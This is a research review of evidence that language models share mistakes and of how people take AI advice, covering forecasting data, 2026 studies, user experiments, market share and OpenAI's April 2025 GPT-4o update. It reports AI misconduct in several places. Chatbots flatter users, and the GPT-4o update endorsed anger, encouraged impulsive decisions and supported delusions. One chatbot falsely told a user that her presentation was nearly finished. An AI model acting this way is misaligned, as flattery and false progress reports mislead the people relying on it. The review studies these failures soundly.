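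Spiro's other figures allow a rough correction. Once each model's average bias is subtracted, the variance of the models' errors is about 0.163, of which 77%, or 0.125, is shared. The combined forecast of the Metaculus community had an average squared error of 0.084. If that forecast was the best possible, 0.084 of each model's error was bad luck that no forecaster could have avoided. Subtracting it from both the shared variance and the total leaves 0.041 out of 0.079, a correlation of about 0.5. The same calculation without the 154 suspect questions gives about 0.6.

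The formula for the effective number of advisors then gives about 1.4 or 1.5 independent forecasters for the three models, compared with 1.2 at a correlation of 0.77. The correction is imprecise, partly because the community may have had news that the models lacked, but it suggests that the models made many of the same misjudgements.

The claim that models are three to five times as correlated as people, however, has no good support here. Spiro took the range for people, 0.1 to 0.3, from a 2014 psychology paper and did not measure it on these questions. If individual human forecasts of the same events were scored in the same way, the scores would also contain the outcome and could easily have a correlation far above 0.3.

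Spiro then looked for signs that human forecasters had adopted the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved slightly toward the models' later forecasts, but they had also moved toward the truth. After Spiro adjusted for the movement toward the truth, a gap of 10 percentage points between the community and the models was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points toward the models. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points toward them.

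This does not show that people were unaffected. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Spiro thinks it would have needed about 500 questions to do so reliably. It also covers only the first months after ChatGPT's release, before anyone could consult the three models Spiro used. Metaculus forecasters, whose combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of these models, also had less reason than most people to copy an AI.

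Spiro compared the biases of people and models across five subjects. Before ChatGPT's release, people had overestimated the chance of technological events by 25 percentage points, and the models overestimated it by the same amount. Across all five subjects, the human and AI biases had a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation was −0.28 for questions that closed after ChatGPT's release. Spiro infers that the models learned existing human biases.

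That explanation is plausible, but with only five subjects, the change between the two periods could easily be due to chance. The shared outcomes are also a problem here. Most of the questions closed before ChatGPT appeared, so the models' biases and the earlier human biases depend largely on the same events. If fewer inventions than expected happened to arrive on time, both people and models would seem too optimistic about technology.

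### Whether difficult questions explain the agreement

The central objection to these measurements is that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise it in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Nikhil Garg also helped produce the original evidence, as a co-author of the study by Kim and colleagues.

Suppose two models always answer easy questions correctly and toss a coin on hard ones, and half of all questions are hard. Each model is right 75% of the time. If their mistakes were spread evenly over all questions, both would be wrong on 6.25% of them. Instead, both are wrong on 12.5%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.33, even though their coin tosses are independent.

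In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face data using item response theory, a method that designers of school exams use. It estimates each model's chance of answering a question correctly from the model's ability and the question's difficulty. They applied it to each answer option separately to account for tempting wrong answers too, then measured how much agreement was left. On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models now agreed slightly less than expected. On the Hugging Face data, the excess shrank, but some remained.

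Their second experiment shows why this result cannot establish whether the models share blind spots. Nobody can observe a question's difficulty directly, so the method estimates it from how many models answer incorrectly. If all the models share a blind spot, the method will rate the questions in it as hard instead of detecting the blind spot.

To demonstrate this, Jo and colleagues trained 57 small models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees and were bound to behave alike. When the researchers analysed only the random forests, they found almost no excess agreement. They could detect the similarity only after adding other kinds of models, which made mistakes on different people. OpenAI's models on HELM also looked independent until the researchers added models from other companies.

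HELM's models may therefore be independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may all be so similar that the method cannot detect the similarity. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell which from the data. The results were clearer for the Hugging Face models, which are more varied. When the researchers allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, these models fell into two groups. The groups corresponded more closely to who had developed the models than to any difference between subjects such as mathematics and reading, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the similarity is real.

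Either explanation is a problem for someone seeking a second opinion. When the coin-tossing models agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right 83% of the time, whereas models with evenly spread mistakes would be right 90% of the time. A patient who cannot tell which questions are hard will trust the coin-tossing models' agreement too much, even though neither model influenced the other.

Difficulty matters more for the comparison with human advisors, because two surgeons also tend to fail on the same hard cases. If difficulty explains most of the agreement between models, two models' opinions may be almost as independent of each other as two surgeons' opinions. None of these researchers measured how often individual human experts make the same mistakes on the same questions, so the evidence does not show whether models share mistakes more often than experts do.

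### Results from 2026

More recent measurements suggest that newer models still share many mistakes. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined how leading models judge which of two answers is better. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave true and false claims to 15 models that anyone can download, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity.

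| Measurement | Error correlation within a provider or model family | Error correlation between providers or families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixture of easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder test | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, judging answers | 0.40 (Gemini models only) | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Switching to another provider reduces the correlation a little in most of these tests, but the errors remain far from independent. At a correlation of 0.4, a group of models of any size is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent models.

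The judging study partly answers the objection about difficulty. It estimated how hard each item was from the errors of a separate group of weaker models, which had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Adjusting for this estimate hardly changed the correlation between the leading models' errors, so they seem to share mistakes that the weaker models do not make. However, an item that is easy for weak models might still be hard for strong ones. And if some of the official judgements were wrong, the better models would also appear to make the same mistakes.

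Gorbett and colleagues found that lower correlation gave surprisingly little protection. Pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, both accept a false claim with probability

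p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, but keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. A more accurate second model can therefore be a better check than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

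Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model gets the same question wrong. Chen gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), whereas the correlations between pairs implied about 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, and an error in the answer key would make every model look wrong. Multiple-choice tests may conceal such cases, because in a large group some model is likely to guess the right option. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without listing options, all the models tested were wrong on the same 12.7% of them.

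Other results from the same work support the opposing view. On the harder test in the table, the best of the 15 models was right 85% of the time, but for 97% of the questions, at least one model was right. This means that for four-fifths of the questions the best model missed, some other model had the right answer, though a few of those answers were probably lucky. The remaining problem is knowing which model to believe. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing a model for each question on the easier tests, and none did noticeably better than always using the best one.

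### Why models make the same mistakes

Shared training data is the most common explanation for why models make the same mistakes. All the large providers train their models on much of the public internet, so a misconception that is widespread online can end up in every model. Spiro's finding that the models had the same biases as people, if it holds up, would fit this explanation.

Providers also use similar methods to turn a model trained on a great deal of text into a helpful assistant. They train it to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly, which may teach different models the same habits. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in models trained this way.

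Models may also learn from one another. Developers sometimes train new models on text that older ones wrote, and AI-written text also spreads across the websites that later models learn from. Jiang and colleagues suggest this and shared data sources as possible reasons why models from different companies use the same phrases, but the companies do not disclose enough about their training for outsiders to check. Learning from another model's text might also explain the near-identical mistakes of the Google and Writer models, although an undisclosed common origin would explain them just as well.

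A shared design seems less likely to be the main cause. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network, and Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same basic design. But Goel and colleagues' early results suggest that using a different type of network, Mamba, may not be enough to make a model's mistakes more distinctive. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) links shared wrong answers on ten families of tests to similarities in how models generate text. This link is a clue to the cause, but the similarities could themselves result from shared data or training.

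All this evidence is indirect. A direct test would train several large models that differed only in their data, or only in their later training, and compare their mistakes. If later training is mainly responsible for the shared mistakes, providers could vary it without building a new model from scratch. If the cause is shared data, even a provider with quite different methods would offer little independent advice, and people would do better to consult a source with different information, such as a surgeon who has examined the patient.

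## Experiments on how people use and judge AI advice

People could make up for the mistakes that models share, but they would have to notice when an AI is wrong, give less weight to sources with a common origin, and leave a provider whose advice had failed them. Premise 7 of the argument is that people do not do this. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of that premise, mostly in online experiments lasting an hour or less.

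### How people treat human advice

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Yaniv and Kleinberger asked participants to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them an advisor's estimates and let them revise their own. Participants gave their own first guesses more weight than the advice. They changed that weight as they got to know the advisor, whose reputation fell faster than it rose.

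*Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva et al., 2023) reviews this research and reports that a couple of bad suggestions could ruin a previously good advisor's reputation. People adjusted their trust even when nobody told them the right answers, because they could see that some of the advice was implausible. Persistently bad advice still shifted their final estimates by about 10%, compared with about 30% for average advice and almost 50% for the best advice.

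People are worse at noticing when several sources share an origin. Treating such sources as separate evidence is called correlation neglect, which *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) demonstrated by asking participants to estimate an unknown number. One group saw four independent signals about the number. The other group saw the first signal and three averages, each of the first signal and one of the other three.

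If the signals are 200, 100, 100 and 100, the best estimate is their average, 125. The second group sees 200, 150, 150 and 150. Someone who averages these figures gets 162.5, because the first signal counts for 62.5% of the answer instead of 25%. The second group could have worked out the original signals with simple arithmetic, but many participants took the reports at face value. Most of them had the math skills to do this, and their estimates improved greatly when the researchers drew their attention to the overlap.

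Yousif, Aboody and Keil found something similar with news articles in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019). Some participants read several articles that reached the same conclusion from different primary sources. Others read articles that all relied on a single primary source. Both groups were equally confident in the conclusion, even when they had just said that independent sources would be more convincing.

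Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) offered a more charitable explanation in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*: readers may have doubted that the different primary sources were independent. When the researchers made it clear that the sources were independent, readers did give more weight to the true consensus.

People can therefore take a shared origin into account if someone points it out. Users of AI advisors rarely get this information, because providers disclose little about their models' training data.

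### Whether people notice that an AI is wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad AI advisor. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed some AIs to always argue for the right answer, some to argue for it half the time and some to always argue for the wrong one.

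When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned which AI to trust. They went on to follow a consistently helpful AI 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they did not learn which AI to trust, and followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

This differs from the older finding that people can judge advisors without feedback, probably because these questions were harder to judge. In a preliminary test, students answered only 47% of them correctly, slightly worse than chance. Most people, by contrast, can tell that an advisor who puts the French Revolution in 1650 is unreliable. Like those students, someone who asks an AI about back surgery usually knows too little to judge the answer.

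Trust in the AI also started high and fell only when people saw it make mistakes. A good record therefore did little to increase trust, but it could still make a later falsehood more dangerous. In the first experiment, AIs that had been right in four conversations persuaded people of false answers in the fifth.

People have some ability to tell good AI advice from bad, but it is limited. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong.

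The quality of an AI's reasons may matter less than one would hope. Sergeeva and colleagues asked 300 Americans to rate how likely ten health claims were to be true, then showed them an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time. More than half of the participants moved toward the AI's verdict even when it gave no reasons. Some participants saw irrelevant explanations, such as a remark about cats when the claim was about people. The type of explanation made some difference, but often less than simply receiving a verdict.

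#### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who admit they don't know something have a reason to look for another source. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that AI advice almost eliminates such admissions. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so the AI was nearly always wrong.

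In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. The third experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of its participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Gave the right answer | Average confidence |
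|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 74 |

With these payments, answering makes sense only for someone who is more than 50% sure. People who could consult the AI were confident enough to answer almost every question, although they were right only about one time in six. Being paid did make them more careful in another way, because they asked the AI for help slightly less often and got more answers right. Reminders of the payments before every question led people with access to the AI to decline 8% of the time instead of 2%, compared with 41% for people who got the same reminders but had no AI.

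In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI answers do at the top of many search results. People still almost never declined to answer, so the effect does not depend on their choosing to consult an AI.

These experiments are little help in estimating how often AI advice misleads people, because the researchers selected questions on which the AI would fail. They also used a fairly weak model, and stronger ones often answered all but the hardest question correctly. If an AI is usually right, a person who stops saying "I don't know" may be making a sensible choice. The harm comes when the AI is wrong. In the experiments, people gave up their doubts even when the AI had no good basis for its answer, and they had no sign that it lacked one.

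### When several AIs agree

A cautious user might ask several AIs instead of one. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied this with 348 people in Japan, 260 of whom took part in a comparison of panels of one, three and five AIs. Each participant made 50 predictions about people described in short profiles. Depending on their group, they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want a second date. They gave a first answer, read the AIs' advice and gave a final answer.

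The advisors were decision trees, which are much simpler than chatbots. A decision tree is a kind of flowchart that reaches a prediction through a series of questions, in this case about the profile. Each tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), and GPT-4o put the reasons for each prediction into readable sentences.

With three AIs instead of one, average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. The number of AIs made no clear difference on the reoffending task. Panels of five did no better than panels of three on any task, partly because people gained nothing from advice that split three to two.

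Agreement had a strong effect. The table shows what people with three advisors did when their first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Corrected their own mistake: AIs unanimous | Corrected their own mistake: AIs split | Kept their own right answer: AIs unanimous | Kept their own right answer: AIs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
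| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A unanimous panel therefore helped people who were wrong but misled people who were right. One participant explained, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". With five advisors, a single dissent made people less likely to follow the majority on the reoffending and dating tasks, but the effect on the income task was unclear. People also became more confident after unanimous advice and less confident after a close split.

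Following the AIs was often reasonable, although Tsuchiya and Baba call participants' response to unanimous AI advice over-reliance. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time, so on average they would have done better to follow a single advisor who was right 70% of the time. If three such advisors were independent, they would be right in 93% of the cases where they all agreed.

The trees were not independent, because they were all trained on the same 500 cases. Participants had no way to judge how much this mattered. The experiment also did not compare panels of separate AIs with panels of near-copies, so it cannot show whether people would discount the copies. The older experiments on correlation neglect suggest that many people would not discount them unless prompted.

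Making the three AI advisors seem more human, with faces, names and a chatty style, did not make people more accurate or more likely to follow the majority.

### Whether AI advice makes people's choices more alike

A chatbot that agrees with everyone might drive people apart by pushing each person further in the direction they already favour. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 Americans and 30 tasks that economists often use, such as investing money, sharing a prize with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

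The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But it brought participants who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chat, the two groups' average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how much choices normally vary). After a chat, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth.

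The researchers surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% wrongly predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap. The experts had just answered questions about sycophancy, which may have made them more pessimistic.

Sycophancy still had some effect. When the researchers told the chatbot to help users feel confident in their leaning, 77% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning, and the gap between participants with opposing leanings was about the same as without any chat. Users apparently allow for a normal amount of flattery but not an unusual amount.

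#### Learning or lost diversity

The convergence was partly due to learning, since people who start on opposite sides of the right answer move closer together as their errors shrink. On the seven tasks that had a right answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by an average of 0.12 standard deviations.

The other 23 tasks, such as deciding how much of a prize to share, are harder to interpret because they have no objectively correct answer. Participants who initially disagreed converged on these tasks too. Conlon and Schwardmann think this happened because the chatbot mentioned things people had overlooked, and they found more convergence in conversations where it stated more facts. But every participant talked to one of two OpenAI models. If those models favor a particular view of what is fair or prudent, participants would also converge without learning anything.

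Learning and lost diversity can also happen at the same time. Suppose four people guess a number whose true value is 100. Their guesses are 60, 80, 120 and 140, so they miss by 30 on average, but the average of their guesses is exactly right. An AI tells them all that the answer is 110, and each moves halfway toward it. Their new guesses are 85, 95, 115 and 125. Each person is now closer to the truth, and their average miss has fallen to 15. But the average of their guesses is now 105, so the group has become less accurate.

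Individual errors can therefore get smaller even as useful diversity is lost. To detect that loss, researchers would have to check whether the remaining errors point in the same direction, but Conlon and Schwardmann report only their size. Their main measure also compares the averages of two groups, so it could shrink even if choices within each group became more varied.

The chatbot narrowed the gap by about 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least once a week and by 0.10 among the rest. The researchers suggest that frequent users may be better at seeing through flattery, but they may instead be more willing to do what an AI recommends.

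Sycophancy may preserve some diversity, because a model that adapts to its users gives different people different advice. Maier and colleagues saw this kind of adaptation in their donation experiment, where people trusted AI advisors more than human ones but did not act differently. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to split £97 between a person and a malaria charity, it gave everything to the charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, it suggested an average donation of about £37, almost the same as human advisors did. Making a model less sycophantic might therefore improve its advice but also make users' choices more alike.

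The clearest evidence that AI makes people's choices more alike comes from people who let an AI choose for them. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that AI agents made people's choices less distinctive and less diverse. Giving the agents personal information helped keep people's choices different from one another's, but it narrowed the range of things each person chose. People who only receive advice can still reject it, so advice probably has a weaker effect.

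### Which advisors people prefer

The donation experiment, which had 572 participants, gives some reason to doubt that people will protect themselves by choosing advisors who challenge them. In it, 87% of the AI advisors affirmed what the person was planning to do, compared with 47% of the human advisors. Participants noticed that the AI was more agreeable but still rated its advice as more convincing and of higher quality. They also tended to see agreeable advisors, whether AI or human, as less manipulative.

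The AI advisors may have deserved some of this praise, since they wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisors, gave more facts about the charity and explained their recommendations more often. The human advisors were other participants with no special knowledge, so the experiment does not show that people prefer an AI to a professional. Jones and colleagues also used participants as human advisors, and found that people followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65%.

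But people do not always want an advisor who agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors. In one example, a parent who puts family first had to choose between a promotion and time with the children. One advisor recommended family time because children need their parents. Another recommended it because refusing the promotion now would leave the parent free for a bigger offer later. The third appealed to the children's interests but recommended the promotion, because the extra money would help to care for them.

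Participants chose the third kind of advisor most often, in 40% of cases. They seem to have valued someone who shared their concerns but reached a different conclusion. Such an advisor adds some diversity, but only a limited amount, because an advisor who starts from the user's own values is unlikely to question them. Participants' preference for this kind of advisor weakened when they considered the same advisors for new tasks.

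Participants also became more careful as the AI gained more control. They chose to use no advisor 12% of the time when the AI would only give advice, compared with 38% when it would act for the user. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that people see handing over a decision as riskier than asking for an opinion. Someone who follows an AI's advice without checking it may be taking much the same risk without noticing.

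### Whether people punish an AI that fails them

Reputation protects people only if advisors lose business when they make mistakes. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants, on whom people blame for a mistake. Participants read about a mistake by an AI system or a human official in a public service, such as the award of disability benefits, and then judged how likely another AI system or another official was to fail as well. They generalised more from one AI system to another than from one person to another, because they saw AI systems as more alike.

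This spread of blame gives the whole industry a reason to prevent scandals, but it gives a single provider less reason to be more careful than its rivals, because they all share the blame for one another's mistakes. Customers who think that every AI would have made the same mistake also have no reason to switch. They are partly right, since models often choose the same wrong answers.

People's tendency to see AI systems as alike when one fails fits poorly with how they respond when several agree. If they think the systems are alike, they should be less impressed when three of them agree. The two findings come from different people doing different tasks, so it is unclear whether the same person would make both judgements.

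People rely less on an AI after seeing it fail, but often not by much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new task that would earn them 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

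| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average amount people would pay | Value of the chance if the tool kept the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The number of failures affected what people would pay much less than it affected what the tool was worth. People undervalued the good tool and priced the bad one about right, so they were insensitive to quality rather than too trusting. Some of this insensitivity was reasonable, because ten attempts are a small sample and participants had to write the instructions for the new task themselves. But a provider whose customers react this weakly would gain little by reducing its error rate.

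Surveys also find mild reactions to AI errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of users said that false statements by an AI had not changed their trust in AI systems, 20% reported a minor loss of trust and 31% a significant one. Some of the last group had not known that AIs invent things until they saw an example in the survey. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) classified people's reactions to different chatbot errors. About 18% of reactions to an invented claim expressed distrust, and 15% mentioned using the AI differently in future. For an ordinary factual error, both figures were about 9%.

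Interviews suggest one reason why people keep using AI after it fails them. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an American business owner called Rhonda describes a chatbot that repeatedly told her an investor presentation was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She had to make the presentation herself but kept using AI, partly because it had earlier helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. A medical student laughed off an invented figure in investment advice. These people weighed one failure against many benefits, as someone might when a good doctor makes a mistake.

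None of this work directly measures whether people move to another provider after an error. In the closest evidence, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants after each chat whether they would like the same chatbot or a different one next time. Participants chose the same one 65% of the time. Without knowing which model they had used, they kept the newer GPT-5.2 about 5 percentage points more often than the older GPT-4o. They were also slightly less likely to keep the more sycophantic version. People can therefore tell better chatbots from worse ones to some extent, so competition could favor the better ones. But participants were judging how useful a conversation felt, and a confident wrong answer can feel useful.

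When a human and an AI work together, people may blame the human. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with an academic advisor. Some advisors overlooked an invalid choice, which either they or an AI later corrected. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule, but people had less trust in the advisors who had made a mistake and were less willing to use them again. They did not trust the AI more for catching the error.

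The researchers did not test the opposite case, in which a human passes on an AI's mistake. If people still blamed the human, professionals would have a strong reason to check AI advice before repeating it. The AI's provider would have less to fear, because the human's reputation would suffer instead.

### What short online tasks cannot show

The experiments on feedback compare people who learn the truth within minutes with people who never learn it. Feedback on most real advice falls somewhere between the two. A cook learns the same evening that a recipe was bad, a tax mistake may be discovered after a year, and a patient may never learn that an operation was unnecessary. Researchers would have to follow users for months to measure the benefit of late or uncertain feedback.

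Laboratory rules also remove some ordinary protections. Jones and colleagues told participants not to look up the initial questions, and Tsuchiya and Baba banned other AI tools. Outside an experiment, a worried patient can search for a medical guideline, ask a nurse or wait a week. Participants also work alone, so they cannot warn one another. Reputation worked among the Maghribi traders because they shared news of misconduct. These conditions may make people look more helpless than they are.

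Other features of these experiments could make people look more careful than they are. Participants know researchers are watching, and in many experiments they give their own answer before seeing the AI's. At home, people often ask the AI first and never form a view that could conflict with its answer. They may also have used the same AI successfully for years, whereas a typical participant has used the advisor for only a few minutes.

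Real decisions can also have higher stakes than these experiments. Losing 10 cents made people somewhat more careful, so someone deciding about surgery might check much more thoroughly. But people making serious decisions often know little about the subject and badly want a particular answer. No ethics committee would let researchers deliberately give patients wrong advice about an operation, so evidence on such decisions has to come mainly from observing how people use existing AI advisors.

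## What has been observed since AI advice came into wide use

More than a billion people now bring their own problems to AI advisors, and usage figures show that they depend on a few providers. Twice in 2025, one of those providers changed its model for all its users at once.

### How concentrated AI advice is

OpenAI's products have 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide, according to the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a report by the marketing agency Momentic, compares visits to the websites of seven large chatbots, using estimates from the analytics company Similarweb.

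| Share of visits to the seven chatbots | February 2025 | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 76.5% | 73.1% | 56.6% |
| Gemini (Google) | 5.6% | 14.0% | 24.7% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 1.4% | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| The other four | 16.6% | 10.5% | 6.9% |
| Chance that two random visits went to the same chatbot | 60% | 56% | 40% |

The last row is the sum of the squares of the shares. By that measure the market has become less concentrated, but the three largest chatbots on each of the three dates together received more than 90% of visits. Total visits rose by 27% in the last year.

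These figures leave out Meta AI and the large Chinese assistants, so they overstate the leaders' share of the world's use. They also count use by brand rather than by model. Perplexity sends its users' questions to other companies' models, and Microsoft's Copilot uses both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own. The leader varies by country. ChatGPT had 68% of visits in Britain in September 2026, but Gemini was slightly ahead of it in Italy.

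Other measures give a similar ranking. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* cites Sensor Tower, which counted users instead of visits and put ChatGPT at 46.4%, Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3% at the end of May 2026. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the share rose from a third in 2024. Pew's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had reached 44% of adults and Claude 6% by February 2026.

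The evidence partly confirms premise 3 of the argument, that a few models supply a large and growing share of the advice people act on. A few providers supply most AI advice, and people ask for more of it each year. Nobody has measured what share of all advice comes from AI, or how often people act on it.

### What people ask about

Requests to ChatGPT for practical advice have overtaken requests for help with writing. Practical advice now makes up 28.1% of requests, according to OpenAI data reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). At work, Americans use ChatGPT most often to make decisions, which account for 21.6% of their requests (Rijo, 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*).

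In January 2026, Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reported that a quarter of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked about health every week.

A narrower definition of advice gives a much smaller figure. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted only conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. These made up about 6% of the million conversations from March and April 2026 that researchers sorted with software. Just over half of them concerned health or careers, and another 23% concerned relationships or money. Some users said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, so their alternative to an AI advisor with weak safeguards may be having no advisor.

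Young people ask AI for advice more widely than these percentages suggest. The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 82% had used AI to look something up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. But having asked for advice once doesn't mean that someone depends on it, and in the United States, Britain and Canada, nearly half had used AI no more than a few times in the past month, if at all.

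### Whether people consult several models

Most American users of chatbot apps use only one. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 86% used one, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. The company counted an app only if the person had opened it at least five times in a month. Fortune (2026) reported that when opening an app once was enough to count, about one user in five had several. On the web, about 20% of ChatGPT's weekly users also visited Gemini in the same week, according to figures from the investment firm a16z published in The Decoder.

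Even people with two apps may not be getting second opinions. PYMNTS describes consumers who switch by task, so someone may plan meals with one model and manage money with another. Getting a second opinion would mean asking both the same question, and none of these figures measures how often people do that.

Installing a rival chatbot app rarely draws people away from their first one. For four pairs of apps, Apptopia compared the time users spent in their first app in the 30 days before and after they downloaded the second. In three of the pairs, users spent more time in the first app after the download. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, who spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT.

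People still use other sources, though. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* cites a 95% overlap between ChatGPT users and Google users. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people who wanted personal guidance mentioned that they had also sought help from family, friends, professionals or other sources. The true proportion is probably higher, because people have no particular reason to mention this to a chatbot. But someone who checks an answer on Google may now see an AI-written summary first, and the errors of different providers' models are often correlated.

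### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what caused the problem. Late in training, the company scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones that score well. The April update added a component to the score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This favoured flattery, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI thinks that the ratings and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the part of the score that had been limiting sycophancy.

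The company had tested the update in three relevant ways:

- Standard sets of test questions gave good results, but none of the tests that could have blocked the release measured sycophancy.
- A small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI released it anyway, because the users' reaction was positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

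Users noticed the flattery within days and complained, as did AI experts and former technology executives. Several journalists contacted Willison (2025) about it. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the written instructions that a provider adds to every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The full reversal came about five days after the first release.

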